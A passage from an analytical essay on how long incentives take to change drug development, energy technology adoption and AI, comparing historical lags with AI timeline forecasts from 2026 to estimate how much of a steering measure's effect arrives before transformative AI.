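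But the new pills were less useful than the earlier ones. The same extra percentage point was associated with a 3.2 percent smaller gain in median survival. Bennette and colleagues had expected this, because companies in a hurry would tend to reuse known targets, and insurers had to cover the pills even if they were little better than existing treatments. A count of approvals therefore overstates how much of the medical benefit had arrived.

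Basic research hardly responded. Byrski and colleagues counted nearly 450,000 US scientific papers on 129 groups of diseases from 1997 to 2016. More than ten years after the law, the same 23-point difference in Medicare share was associated with only 6.9 percent more papers, statistically indistinguishable from no change. Papers with an author at a company rose by 22.7 percent, but mostly in work connected to trials and products. Papers by scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, didn't respond.

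This result doesn't rule out a response. The margin of error is wide enough to allow a rise in papers almost as large as the rise in drug discoveries, and a small effect might take longer to appear than the study lasted. Still, there is good reason to expect little response, because university scientists depend on grants and the respect of colleagues, and a larger market for a drug gives them neither. Acemoglu and Linn's 2003 draft also found no significant link between market size and drug patents, though they warned that it is difficult to match patents to types of drug.

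A government can pay for more early research directly, but it has to wait for the results. Blume-Kohout (2012), in *Does Targeted, Disease‐Specific Public Research Funding Influence Pharmaceutical Innovation?*, followed NIH grants for different diseases from 1975 to 2006. A lasting 10 percent increase in funding for a disease led to about 4.5 percent more related drugs entering Phase I, after a lag of up to 12 years, the longest delay the analysis allowed for. Blume-Kohout reported the total effect but not how much of it came in each year, so the study doesn't give a median lag.

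Blume-Kohout found no increase in Phase III trials. Drugs that had recently entered Phase I may have needed more time to get that far, or companies may have decided that the extra candidates weren't worth putting through the most expensive stage of testing. If the second explanation is right, funding research on a disease won't lead to more Phase III trials unless somebody also expects to make money from the treatment.

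Toole (2012), in *The impact of public basic research on industrial innovation*, found that NIH spending on basic research led to more new drugs and contributed at the earliest stage of discovery. Popp reports Toole's estimate of the delay as 17 to 24 years from the first public funding to the company's application for approval. An earlier version of the study, as summarised by the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, put the average time to a commercial drug at 17 to 19 years. The exact figure depends on how one adds up many years of past spending, but Blume-Kohout's result implies a similar delay. Blume-Kohout found a lag of up to 12 years from grant to first human trial, and the nine years that Popp gives from that trial to application bring the total to as much as 21 years.

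Almost every new drug depends on this slow stage. In *Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016*, Galkina Cleary, Beierlein and colleagues linked NIH-funded research to all 210 new drugs the FDA approved in those years. More than 90 percent of the money had gone into basic research on the drugs' targets, and the rest into research on the drugs themselves. Basic research is often useful for a disease the funder didn't have in mind, so studies that match grants to drugs for the same disease miss part of the benefit.

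### Bigger markets that pay too little

Companies don't always respond to a larger market, even after several years. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to millions of adults who hadn't qualified before. Garthwaite, Sachs and Stern (2021), in *Which Markets (Don't) Drive Pharmaceutical Innovation?*, examined almost 58,000 US trials that began between 2004 and 2016. For conditions common among the newly insured, they found no increase in early trials, late trials or trials of new uses for existing drugs.

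The difference from Part D is probably due to Medicaid's lower prices, not the number of patients, because the two reforms led to similar increases in prescriptions. By law, Medicaid pays no more than the lowest price that any private insurer pays, and it receives further discounts. In 2017, its average price for top-selling drugs, after discounts, was 35 percent of Medicare's. Garthwaite and colleagues suggest that the extra sales weren't profitable enough to change decisions about trials.

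Slowness is a less likely explanation, since companies had started more trials within two years of Part D. In the notation of the argument that steering comes too late, the eventual effect $E$ was close to zero, so it made no difference how quickly $F(t)$ rose.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 reduces the reward for developing some drugs by letting Medicare negotiate the prices of some of the drugs it spends the most on. Small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, become eligible as early as 7 years after approval, and large-molecule drugs, such as antibodies, as early as 11. The first negotiated prices took effect in January 2026, so any change in research before then would be in anticipation of them.

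*The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments* reports a 35 percent fall in launches of early-stage trials and a 68 percent fall in funding for early-stage small-molecule drugs. The law can't explain the whole decline, because interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and investors had begun to leave biotechnology the year before. The typical investment in small molecules also fell relative to the typical investment in large ones. This is better evidence of the law's influence, since the law treats small molecules more harshly, though investors may have had other reasons to prefer antibodies.

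The law could also discourage companies from testing approved drugs for new uses. *The Inflation Reduction Act and Drug Development* points out that companies often begin such trials around or after the time a drug becomes eligible for negotiation, which would leave them fewer years to recover the cost. These decisions could change quickly, because a company can cancel a planned trial much faster than it can discover a new drug. Any effect on the number of new medicines would take about a decade to appear.

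### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines look like the best counterexample to these long lags. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer just over nine weeks later, and the British regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop.

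Money and urgency shortened the Covid-19 vaccine trials mainly by removing the waits between phases. A company normally finishes one phase, studies the results, and decides whether the next is worth the cost. In 2020 companies planned the later phases while the earlier ones were still running, and Pfizer and BioNTech combined all three into one continuous trial in the United States. Regulators reviewed results as they came in instead of waiting for a complete application. A drug company could do much of this in normal times, but it would risk paying for a large trial of a product that would have failed in a small one.

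Governments took over much of that risk. The US government paid for most of Moderna's development and agreed in July 2020 to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion if the vaccine succeeded. Pfizer paid for its own share of the development, so for Pfizer the government was mainly a guaranteed customer. An advance purchase is an unusually strong version of what Part D did, because the company knows how much it can sell and at what price.

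Companies also manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. This allowed vaccination to start within days of authorisation, though it didn't bring authorisation forward. With an ordinary product, a company might build the factory only after the trials had succeeded, and patients would have to wait for it to be built.

The pandemic also sped up vaccine trials by making infections common, which no funder could have arranged. A vaccine trial has to continue until enough people fall ill to show a difference between those who got the vaccine and those who didn't. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 43,000 people and reached its final count of 170 cases by November, less than four months after the main phase began, whereas the same trial for a rare disease might have taken years.

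None of this would have produced a vaccine in 2020 without much older research. In 1990 scientists showed that injecting messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making a protein, into a mouse's muscle made the muscle produce that protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to alter the RNA that reduced the harmful immune reaction to it. Other researchers spent decades developing the tiny fat particles that carry RNA into cells, and in 2018 the FDA approved the first RNA drug that used them.

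Scientists had also learned which part of a coronavirus to target. After the outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, they studied the spike protein that these viruses use to enter cells. In 2017 a team that included NIH researchers described how two small changes would hold the MERS spike in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna and Pfizer used the same changes in their COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca used another method but also drew on earlier work, since its developers had already tested a similar MERS vaccine in people.

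So governments paid for a very fast final stage of development when the slow stages were mostly complete. Byrski and colleagues cite a study of the pandemic by Agarwal and Gaule, who argue that governments may want to accompany any market expansion with incentives for early research.

The search for an HIV vaccine shows how little money and urgency can do when the underlying science is missing. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments and companies then spent billions of dollars on the search, and several candidates reached large trials. Forty years later no vaccine had been approved, because HIV mutates quickly and hides in the body's own cells, and nobody had found a reliable way to make people immune to it.

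## From energy research to installed equipment

New energy equipment often takes longer than a new drug to reach most of the people who could use it, even though it needs no clinical trials. Extra public money for energy research leads to more papers over the next six to ten years, and inventors start citing those papers in patent applications a few years after they appear. Most of the delay comes after that. Nuclear, gas, wind and solar power each took about four decades or more to go from a laboratory prototype to widespread use, although countries adopting a proven technology sometimes reached widespread use in less than ten years.

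### From grants to patents

Popp measured the first step in 2015 by comparing government budgets for energy research in a group of OECD countries with the papers that scientists there published between 1991 and 2011. An extra million dollars had these effects:

| Field | Extra papers | Years over which they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Biofuels | slightly more than 2 | 10 |
| Solar energy | 2.1 | 6 |
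| Wind energy | about 1 | 7 |
| Energy efficiency | just under 0.2 | 10 |

Most of the wind papers came out within three years. In biofuels the effect was still strong in the ninth and tenth years, perhaps because the money had brought new scientists and laboratories into the field, though Popp's data couldn't confirm this. The figure for energy efficiency may be low only because Popp's keyword searches missed many papers in such a varied field.

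Energy prices and policies had little effect on the number of papers, except for fuel prices in biofuels and renewable energy targets in solar. The pattern was much the same in medicine, where drug companies responded to a bigger market but basic research hardly did. Getting more basic science on a subject probably requires funding it directly.

Research budgets can change quickly. US public spending on energy research rose from $2.5 billion in 1975 to $7.8 billion in 1982, then fell to about $3 billion by the mid-1980s. Popp found no sign that a million dollars led to fewer papers in years when a country at least doubled its budget for a technology, even though only so many scientists can work on a subject at short notice. The papers may have been less useful, though. When a country published 10 percent more papers in a year on biofuels, wind or energy efficiency, each paper received nearly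 2 percent fewer citations. This is only indirect evidence about funding, because the estimate relates citations to the number of papers.

Popp then looked at how long US patents took to cite the papers. Most papers were never cited in a patent, and even among the older ones fewer than 10 percent were. For papers published since 2000, a first citation was most likely 8 to 10 years after publication. That lag runs to the date the patent was granted, which was on average five years after the application, so the inventors had applied about three to five years after the paper came out. Related patent applications began about a year after the original funding and continued for 13 years.

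*Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* (Perrons, Jaffe and Le, 2020) started from patents instead and measured how old the cited papers were when the inventor applied. In clean energy, the average age has risen since the 1980s from about five years to about eight. In fossil-fuel technologies, it was about 11 years in the most recent decade.

Eight years is longer than Popp's three to five mainly because Popp timed only the first citation of each paper, while Perrons and colleagues averaged all citations, including those to old classics. The rise from five to eight years isn't clear evidence that inventors have become slower, because clean energy was a young field in the 1980s and had few old papers to cite. As its literature aged, the average age of cited papers would have risen even if inventors were using new results as quickly as before. Perrons and colleagues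 also found matching papers for only 2.8 percent of the patents, so most energy inventions may draw little on recent science, or they may draw on it without citing it.

### The S-shaped curve

After a few years of sales, most new technologies still have very few users. Economists often describe the S-shaped curve of diffusion with the logistic function. If $s$ is the share of eventual users who have already adopted the technology, it grows at the rate

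$$\frac{ds}{dt} = b\,s\,(1-s),$$

where a larger $b$ means faster diffusion.

The epidemic model, in which people adopt a technology after hearing about it from users, leads to this equation. The number of new users depends on both the share of people who can spread the word, $s$, and the share who have yet to hear it, $1-s$, so growth is slow at the start and again at the end. In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass replaced $b\,s$ with $p + q\,s$, where $p$ is the rate at which people adopt independently of others and $q$ is the strength of imitation. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many later models that build on this one.

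In *Models of Technology Diffusion*, Geroski describes the probit model as the leading alternative. In this model, buyers differ in how much they would gain from a technology. Adoption can follow an S-shape even if everybody knows about the technology from the start. As the price of an efficient water heater falls, it becomes worth buying first for the few households that use the most hot water, then for the many that use an average amount, and finally for the few that use the least.

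Governments can help most with demonstrations and publicity if ignorance is the obstacle, and with subsidies if the technology isn't yet worth its price to most people. Economists who combine the two explanations have found that differences among firms account for most of the variation in when firms adopt. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) cites two classic studies of 34 industrial innovations, in which the initial cost, the expected profit and the industry explained most of the differences in how fast they spread. The tin can went from 10 to 90 percent adoption among American brewers in two years, while an electric device for measuring humidity took 52 years among British textile firms.

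A standard measure of how fast a technology spreads is $\Delta t$, the time it takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual users. On the logistic curve, $\Delta t$ equals $\ln 81 / b$, or about $4.4/b$, and going from 1 to 50 percent takes nearly as long, at $4.6/b$. A technology with a $\Delta t$ of 20 years that has reached 1 percent of its eventual users will reach only 3 percent after five more years and 8 percent after ten. In Popp's geometric lag for patents, by contrast, the effect is largest in the first year. A policy can therefore increase patenting for several years while almost nobody uses the new equipment.

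### Forty years to widespread use

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, timed 13 technologies from the first laboratory prototype to widespread use. They defined widespread use as the year when the number of products in use, or the installed capacity of a type of power station, reached 20 percent of its peak. The median was 32 years. It was 27 years for consumer products and equipment that uses energy, such as mobile phones and light bulbs, and 43 years for the four ways of generating electricity:

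| Technology and country | First prototype | On the market | Widespread use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbines, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |

The totals depend heavily on the definition of "widespread." By this measure the car took 69 years, the longest of the 13 technologies, and became widespread in the United States only in 1954, when the number of household vehicles passed 20 percent of its later peak. Americans already had 53 million household vehicles by then, but the number eventually grew to 258 million. For technologies still spreading, Gross and colleagues used the latest figure as the peak, which makes their spread look faster than it will turn out to be. The sample is also small and includes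 only successful technologies.

These are also not response lags, because they are measured from a prototype rather than from a change in incentives. For gas turbines, most of the 46 years in the table had nothing to do with how fast the industry could respond. European rules restricted the use of natural gas for generating electricity from 1975 to 1990. Manufacturers had been selling large turbines of this kind in Japan and France since 1970, so when the restriction ended, British companies could buy a proven product, and the turbines reached widespread use in five years.

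*Lessons from the History of Technology and Global Change* (Wilson and Grubler, 2011) reports longer times because it counts the years until a technology dominates its market. In British energy transitions since the Industrial Revolution, this took about 50 years on average from the first commercial sale and about 100 from the invention. Worldwide, groups of related technologies, such as the engines, mines and railways of the coal age, took 80 to 130 years. The International Energy Agency expected technologies such as long-haul electric trucks and carbon capture to take between 18 and more than 100 years from the first prototype to reach even 1 percent of the market in the first country to adopt them, according to Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020).

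### Solar power

Scientists had produced electricity from light with selenium by the late 1870s, but solar power became practical only in 1954, when Bell Laboratories made a silicon cell. The next year, Bell used such cells to power telephone lines in Georgia. Bistline's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* puts the cost of solar electricity at $300,000 per megawatt-hour in its first commercial use in 1957 and at about $20 in 2019, a 15,000-fold fall that averages about 14 percent a year.

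For their first two decades, solar panels had almost no market except NASA's satellites, according to the think tank MacroPolo. After the 1973 oil crisis, the US government paid for research and bought panels itself. The solar patent boom came in this period and peaked in 1977. But the panels still cost far too much for ordinary use, and American enthusiasm soon faded.

Other countries then took over in turn. Econbrowser's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* describes how Japanese electronics companies sold solar cells to niche markets in the 1980s, and how Japan launched the world's first major subsidy for rooftop panels in 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed producers a price for solar electricity, which quadrupled the market, and German companies developed machines that automated panel manufacturing. In the same decade Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all of them trained in Australia, built much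 larger factories. From 2013 China was also the largest market.

Solar power has grown fastest in recent years. Gregory Nemet, who wrote the standard history of how it became cheap, estimated in 2025 that solar supplied 7 or 8 percent of the world's electricity, up from 1 or 2 percent about six years earlier. Inside Climate News, which interviewed Nemet for *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*, reported that the average price of a panel had fallen by 75 percent since 2017.

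The response lag depends on which policy one starts from. Counting from research funded in 1973 to replace oil, solar took more than forty years to supply even 1 or 2 percent of the world's electricity. Germany reached widespread use, as Gross and colleagues define it, nine years after it guaranteed the price. The German policy worked faster because American and Japanese taxpayers had already paid for much of the development, just as the COVID-19 vaccines drew on decades of earlier research. That threshold for widespread use, 20 percent of peak solar capacity, still supplied only a small share of German electricity.

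### The dispute over fast transitions

Some researchers think history has made people too pessimistic about how quickly energy transitions can happen. In *How Long Will It Take?*, Sovacool (2016) argues that they can be quick and gives ten national or regional examples, including nuclear power in France, better cooking stoves in rural China, bottled gas for cooking in Indonesia, and Brazilian cars that run on either petrol or ethanol.

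Part of the disagreement is about what "transition" means. Sovacool (2021) points out that it might mean a new fuel, new machines that use the fuel, or a new economic or regulatory system. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet replied that the fast examples and the slow historical ones differ in what people measured as well as in speed.

Grubler and colleagues object, for example, that Sovacool timed the rise from 1 to 25 percent of a market, while the studies that found slow transitions usually timed the rise to 50 percent. They doubled Sovacool's times to make the numbers comparable, which gave a range of 6 to 32 years. This correction is too large. On the logistic curve they use, going from 1 to 50 percent takes only about 1.3 times as long as going from 1 to 25 percent. The range should be roughly 4 to 21 years, which is even further from the 47 to 69 years that Western European economies took to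 move away from coal.

Their objection to the Brazilian example is stronger. By 2009 about 90 percent of new cars sold in Brazil could run on either fuel, but in 2010 only 40 percent of registered cars could. Ethanol supplied just 18 percent of the energy for road transport. Regulation can change what people buy almost immediately, but old equipment stays in use until it wears out. When the United States required catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, all new cars had one within a year, but it took 10 years for converters to reach 80 percent of the cars on the road and 20 years to reach 98 percent.

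Sovacool's examples also leave out the early years. Before a technology takes off, it goes through a formative phase, in which companies try out designs, find the first customers and learn what goes wrong. Bento and Wilson, whose results Grubler and colleagues cite, measured this phase in 16 energy technologies, from the first regular sales to adoption by 2.5 percent of potential users. It lasted 22 years on average. Countries that adopt a technology later can learn from the pioneers, which may shorten the phase, but they still need time to gain their own experience, and the phase has often been long for them too.

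Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, found that the more a technology's total capacity grew, the longer the growth took. How fast a small country replaces one kind of stove is therefore a poor guide to how fast the world could replace its power stations.

The fast cases are still relevant to steering, even though Grubler and colleagues explain their speed well. Indonesia gave households free stoves, subsidised the gas and extended its distribution network. A government that will pay for people to switch to a proven product can reasonably hope for something similar within a decade. It can't be certain of this, since India also ran many programmes to change household fuels without comparable success. If the product still needs to be invented, the government should expect a formative phase before rapid adoption begins.

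Even the formative phase can be short in an emergency. Nuclear power, jet aircraft and a new method of refining oil all got through it relatively quickly around the Second World War, when military customers wanted results and cared little about price.

### The causes of delay in energy and in AI

Power stations run for decades, and some grids and buildings last a century. The owner of a working power station has already paid for it, so replacing it saves money only if a new one costs less in total than the old one costs to run. By contrast, a company that offers an AI model over the internet can replace it overnight for every customer, although customers may take years to learn to use the new version well. Data centres are in between, because the buildings last for decades but their owners replace the chips much sooner.

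Solar panels became cheap partly because Chinese companies built enormous factories, and investors will pay for a factory only if they expect to sell what it makes. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but the data centres that run it need advanced chips, which come from a few very expensive factories that take years to build.

**Grids and other networks.** Grubler and colleagues compared the growth of transport in the United States and the Soviet Union. Replacing steam locomotives on existing tracks had a $\Delta t$ of 12 or 13 years, improving the tracks took 26 or 27, and building the railway network took about 40 to 50. For all transport routes together, $\Delta t$ was 80 years in both countries. Slow markets or bad policies are unlikely to explain the same figure in such different economies, so the size and complexity of the networks probably determined the pace of growth. New AI software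 uses the existing internet, but a large new data centre needs as much electricity as a town and often has to wait for a grid connection.

**Permits.** In the United States, local opposition delays large solar farms, and slow permits and inspections make panels more expensive and slower to install. Nemet considers these among the main remaining obstacles to solar power there, now that it is cheap. Data centres also need planning permission, although software development does not, and they may face similar local opposition.

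As producers gain experience, the cost of a new energy technology typically falls by 15 to 20 percent each time its total installed capacity doubles. At 20 percent per doubling, the cost falls by 90 percent after just over ten doublings, when capacity is nearly 1,300 times its original level. If capacity doubles every two years, this takes about two decades.

Costs and capacity change together in these figures, but that doesn't prove that experience causes the savings. Nemet (2006) broke down the fall in the cost of solar cells and attributed only about a tenth of it to experience. Larger factories, more efficient cells and cheaper silicon explained most of the rest. A subsidy that enlarges the market can still lower costs, because manufacturers need customers to justify larger factories, but research can lower them too.

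Software developers also learn from how people use their products. Millions of people can try a new model within weeks of its release, so developers don't have to build a thousand times as many units to learn. Data centre builders learn more slowly because each project takes longer and costs far more than a software update.

The energy record therefore applies to some changes in AI more than others. A laboratory that moves existing computing power from one kind of research to another avoids nearly all of these delays, but a plan that depends on new data centres for safety research does not. Some of the defensive technologies Buterin recommends are also physical equipment. Better computer security is mostly software, but cleaner indoor air means fitting filters or ventilation in millions of buildings, and many owners will wait until the old system fails.

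## How much of an effect arrives in the time left

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will overtake human experts next year or in the second half of the century. Popp's estimates imply that half of the response of energy patents to a new incentive arrives within 3.7 years. At that pace, if there are even odds that transformative AI comes within two years, about 35 percent of the response should arrive before it does. If there are even odds that it comes within 24 years, the figure is 87 percent. For a response that also has to pass through a slower second stage, such as testing or installation, the figures are about 6 and 63 percent.

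### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose, though the group wants companies to do so.

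Simple extrapolations of several recent trends gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their more detailed model, restricted to runs that matched the latest evidence, gave a median of February 2027. The evidence that influenced them most was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before.

The group's forecasts have moved a lot in one year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027. Because these forecasts can change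 this much in a few months, they are a weak basis for any plan that depends on the exact year.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, unless somebody slows AI down. This figure comes from a summary of his view quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

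Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2024 the best models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research hardly needs those abilities, because an AI company is mostly not after the understanding that mathematicians want. It mostly wants to know whether a new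 recipe trains a better model, and it can find out by trying many recipes.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, finds this less convincing. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. They mainly disagree about whether better AI researchers could sustain rapid progress with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify much confidence, and gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Ord is closer to Erdil than to Patel. According to the summary of the July interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord thinks transformative AI is "likely a decade away".

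A much larger group expects to wait longer still. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The panel answered in April and May. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is demanding:

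- The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.
- It must be on sale.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' median would be in the late 2050s. But the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which helped change Patel's mind, so some members may now expect AGI sooner.

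### The milestone matters as much as the date

These forecasts are about different events. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher while most offices carried on as before, and AI that can do all white-collar work might still cost too much to meet LEAP's definition. Sarma and colleagues give a more extreme example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Even for the same milestone, rewording the question could move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

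Another LEAP question comes closer to transformative AI, meaning a change as large as the industrial revolution. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is a "technology of the century" and agriculture a "technology of the millennium". Experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of having at least as much impact as agriculture by 2040. If the industrial revolution belongs at about that level and the yearly chance is constant, the median wait for transformative AI is about 22 years, close to the panel's answer for AGI.

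### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's largest effects will take decades even if the technology improves quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which changed the world only as people found uses for them and reorganised their work.

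Narayanan and Kapoor apply the stages of invention, innovation and diffusion to AI. Companies turn new methods, such as large language models, into products, which people and firms then decide whether to adopt. Wider diffusion may require new habits, new rules and changes in how organisations are run. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention does little to shorten the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow change as their median expectation but attach no probabilities to it.

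Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold this view, although they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. They want researchers to ask how regulators could safely make testing faster.

Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI was writing nearly all the code at many software companies, but that these companies were releasing software only moderately faster and still needed engineers, and that it was unclear whether users were better off. Narayanan expects the same in most office jobs, because even if AI can do every task that someone can specify, people will still do the work between those tasks that is hard to write down.

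This is good evidence that organisations change slowly, but weaker evidence against Lifland and colleagues. Their superhuman AI researcher needs only one customer, the company that built it, and that company would have strong reason to reorganise around it. So both groups could be right, with AI research automated in 2027 and most of the economy changing over the following decades. Narayanan (2026) makes a similar exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, writing that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this is close. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

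### Most past forecasts were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Todd is on the LEAP panel, so some of the forecasts are Todd's own.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
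| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
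| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel on both tests in the first two rows. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, but AI solved one in less than two years.

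A few people expected AI to progress faster than it did. Leaders of AI companies often said that something would happen within six months, and Todd finds that it usually took six to 18 months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to 75 percent. Even so, their scenario, which many people considered extreme, was closer to what happened than most forecasts. In it, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion by then.

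Todd's evidence is some reason to think AGI will also come sooner than most forecasters expect, but most of it concerns test scores and revenue. Someone can expect AGI late because they think AI will progress slowly on tests, or because they think good test scores are a poor guide to whether AI can replace workers. Erdil's timelines are long for the second reason, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In the survey Epoch AI examined, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's progress about as well as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was too small to mean much.

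Todd and most forecasters also expected, correctly, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities far more than its economic effects, roughly as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

### Two clocks

With experts this divided, there is a good case for using probabilities instead of a single date. Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that when experts still disagree after years of evidence, people should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates. Over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five, so anyone planning around a single date would have had to start again several times.

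The eventual effect of a steering measure that starts today can be treated as many small pieces, each arriving at its own time. The geometric lag that Popp used for patents means that every piece still to come has the same chance of arriving in the coming year, however long it has already been delayed. The simplest assumption about AI is that, from today, it also has a constant yearly chance of arriving.

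Call the rate at which a piece arrives $r$ and the rate for AI $h$. In a very short time $dt$, the piece arrives with probability $r\,dt$ and AI with probability $h\,dt$. If neither arrives, the odds for the next instant are exactly the same. Whenever the first of the two does arrive, the chance that it is the piece is therefore

$$\frac{r}{r+h}.$$

An event with a constant rate $r$ has even odds of having happened after $\ln 2/r$ years. If the median lag is $l$ and the median wait for AI is $m$, then $r = \ln 2/l$ and $h = \ln 2/m$. The $\ln 2$ cancels:

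$$\frac{r}{r+h} = \frac{1/l}{1/l + 1/m} = \frac{m}{m+l}.$$

Every piece of the effect has this same chance of arriving before AI, so the chance is also the expected share of the whole effect that arrives before AI, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AI. In the notation of the argument that steering comes too late, this share is the average of $F(T)$. When the two medians are equal, the share is a half.

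Many measures have a second stage that can begin only when the first is finished. Because AI's yearly chance is constant, the median wait is still $m$ years when a piece completes the first stage, provided AI hasn't come by then. The piece then faces a new race with the same formula, and the chance of winning both is the product. For a second stage with a median of nine years, it is

$$\frac{m}{m+3.7} \times \frac{m}{m+9}.$$

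Nine years is a rough, illustrative figure. A new drug takes about that long to go from its first human trials to the application for approval, and German solar power took about that long to go from a guaranteed price to widespread use.

The forecasts imply very different values of $m$. If Christiano's one-in-three chance held every year, the median wait would be 1.7 years. Lifland and colleagues give 35 to 65 percent for the period to the end of 2027, which implies a median between nine months and just under two years.

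| Median wait for AI | Similar forecast | Share of patenting response in time | Share with a nine-year second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Lifland and colleagues | 21% | 2% |
| 2 years | Christiano | 35% | 6% |
| 10 years | Ord | 73% | 38% |
| 14 years | Erdil | 79% | 48% |
| 24 years | LEAP experts | 87% | 63% |

On the shortest timelines, the argument that steering comes too late is nearly right for measures with two slow stages. It is much weaker for research effort, because a fifth to a third of the response would still arrive in time. By Erdil's date, about half of even the two-stage response would have arrived.

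### Where the formula goes wrong

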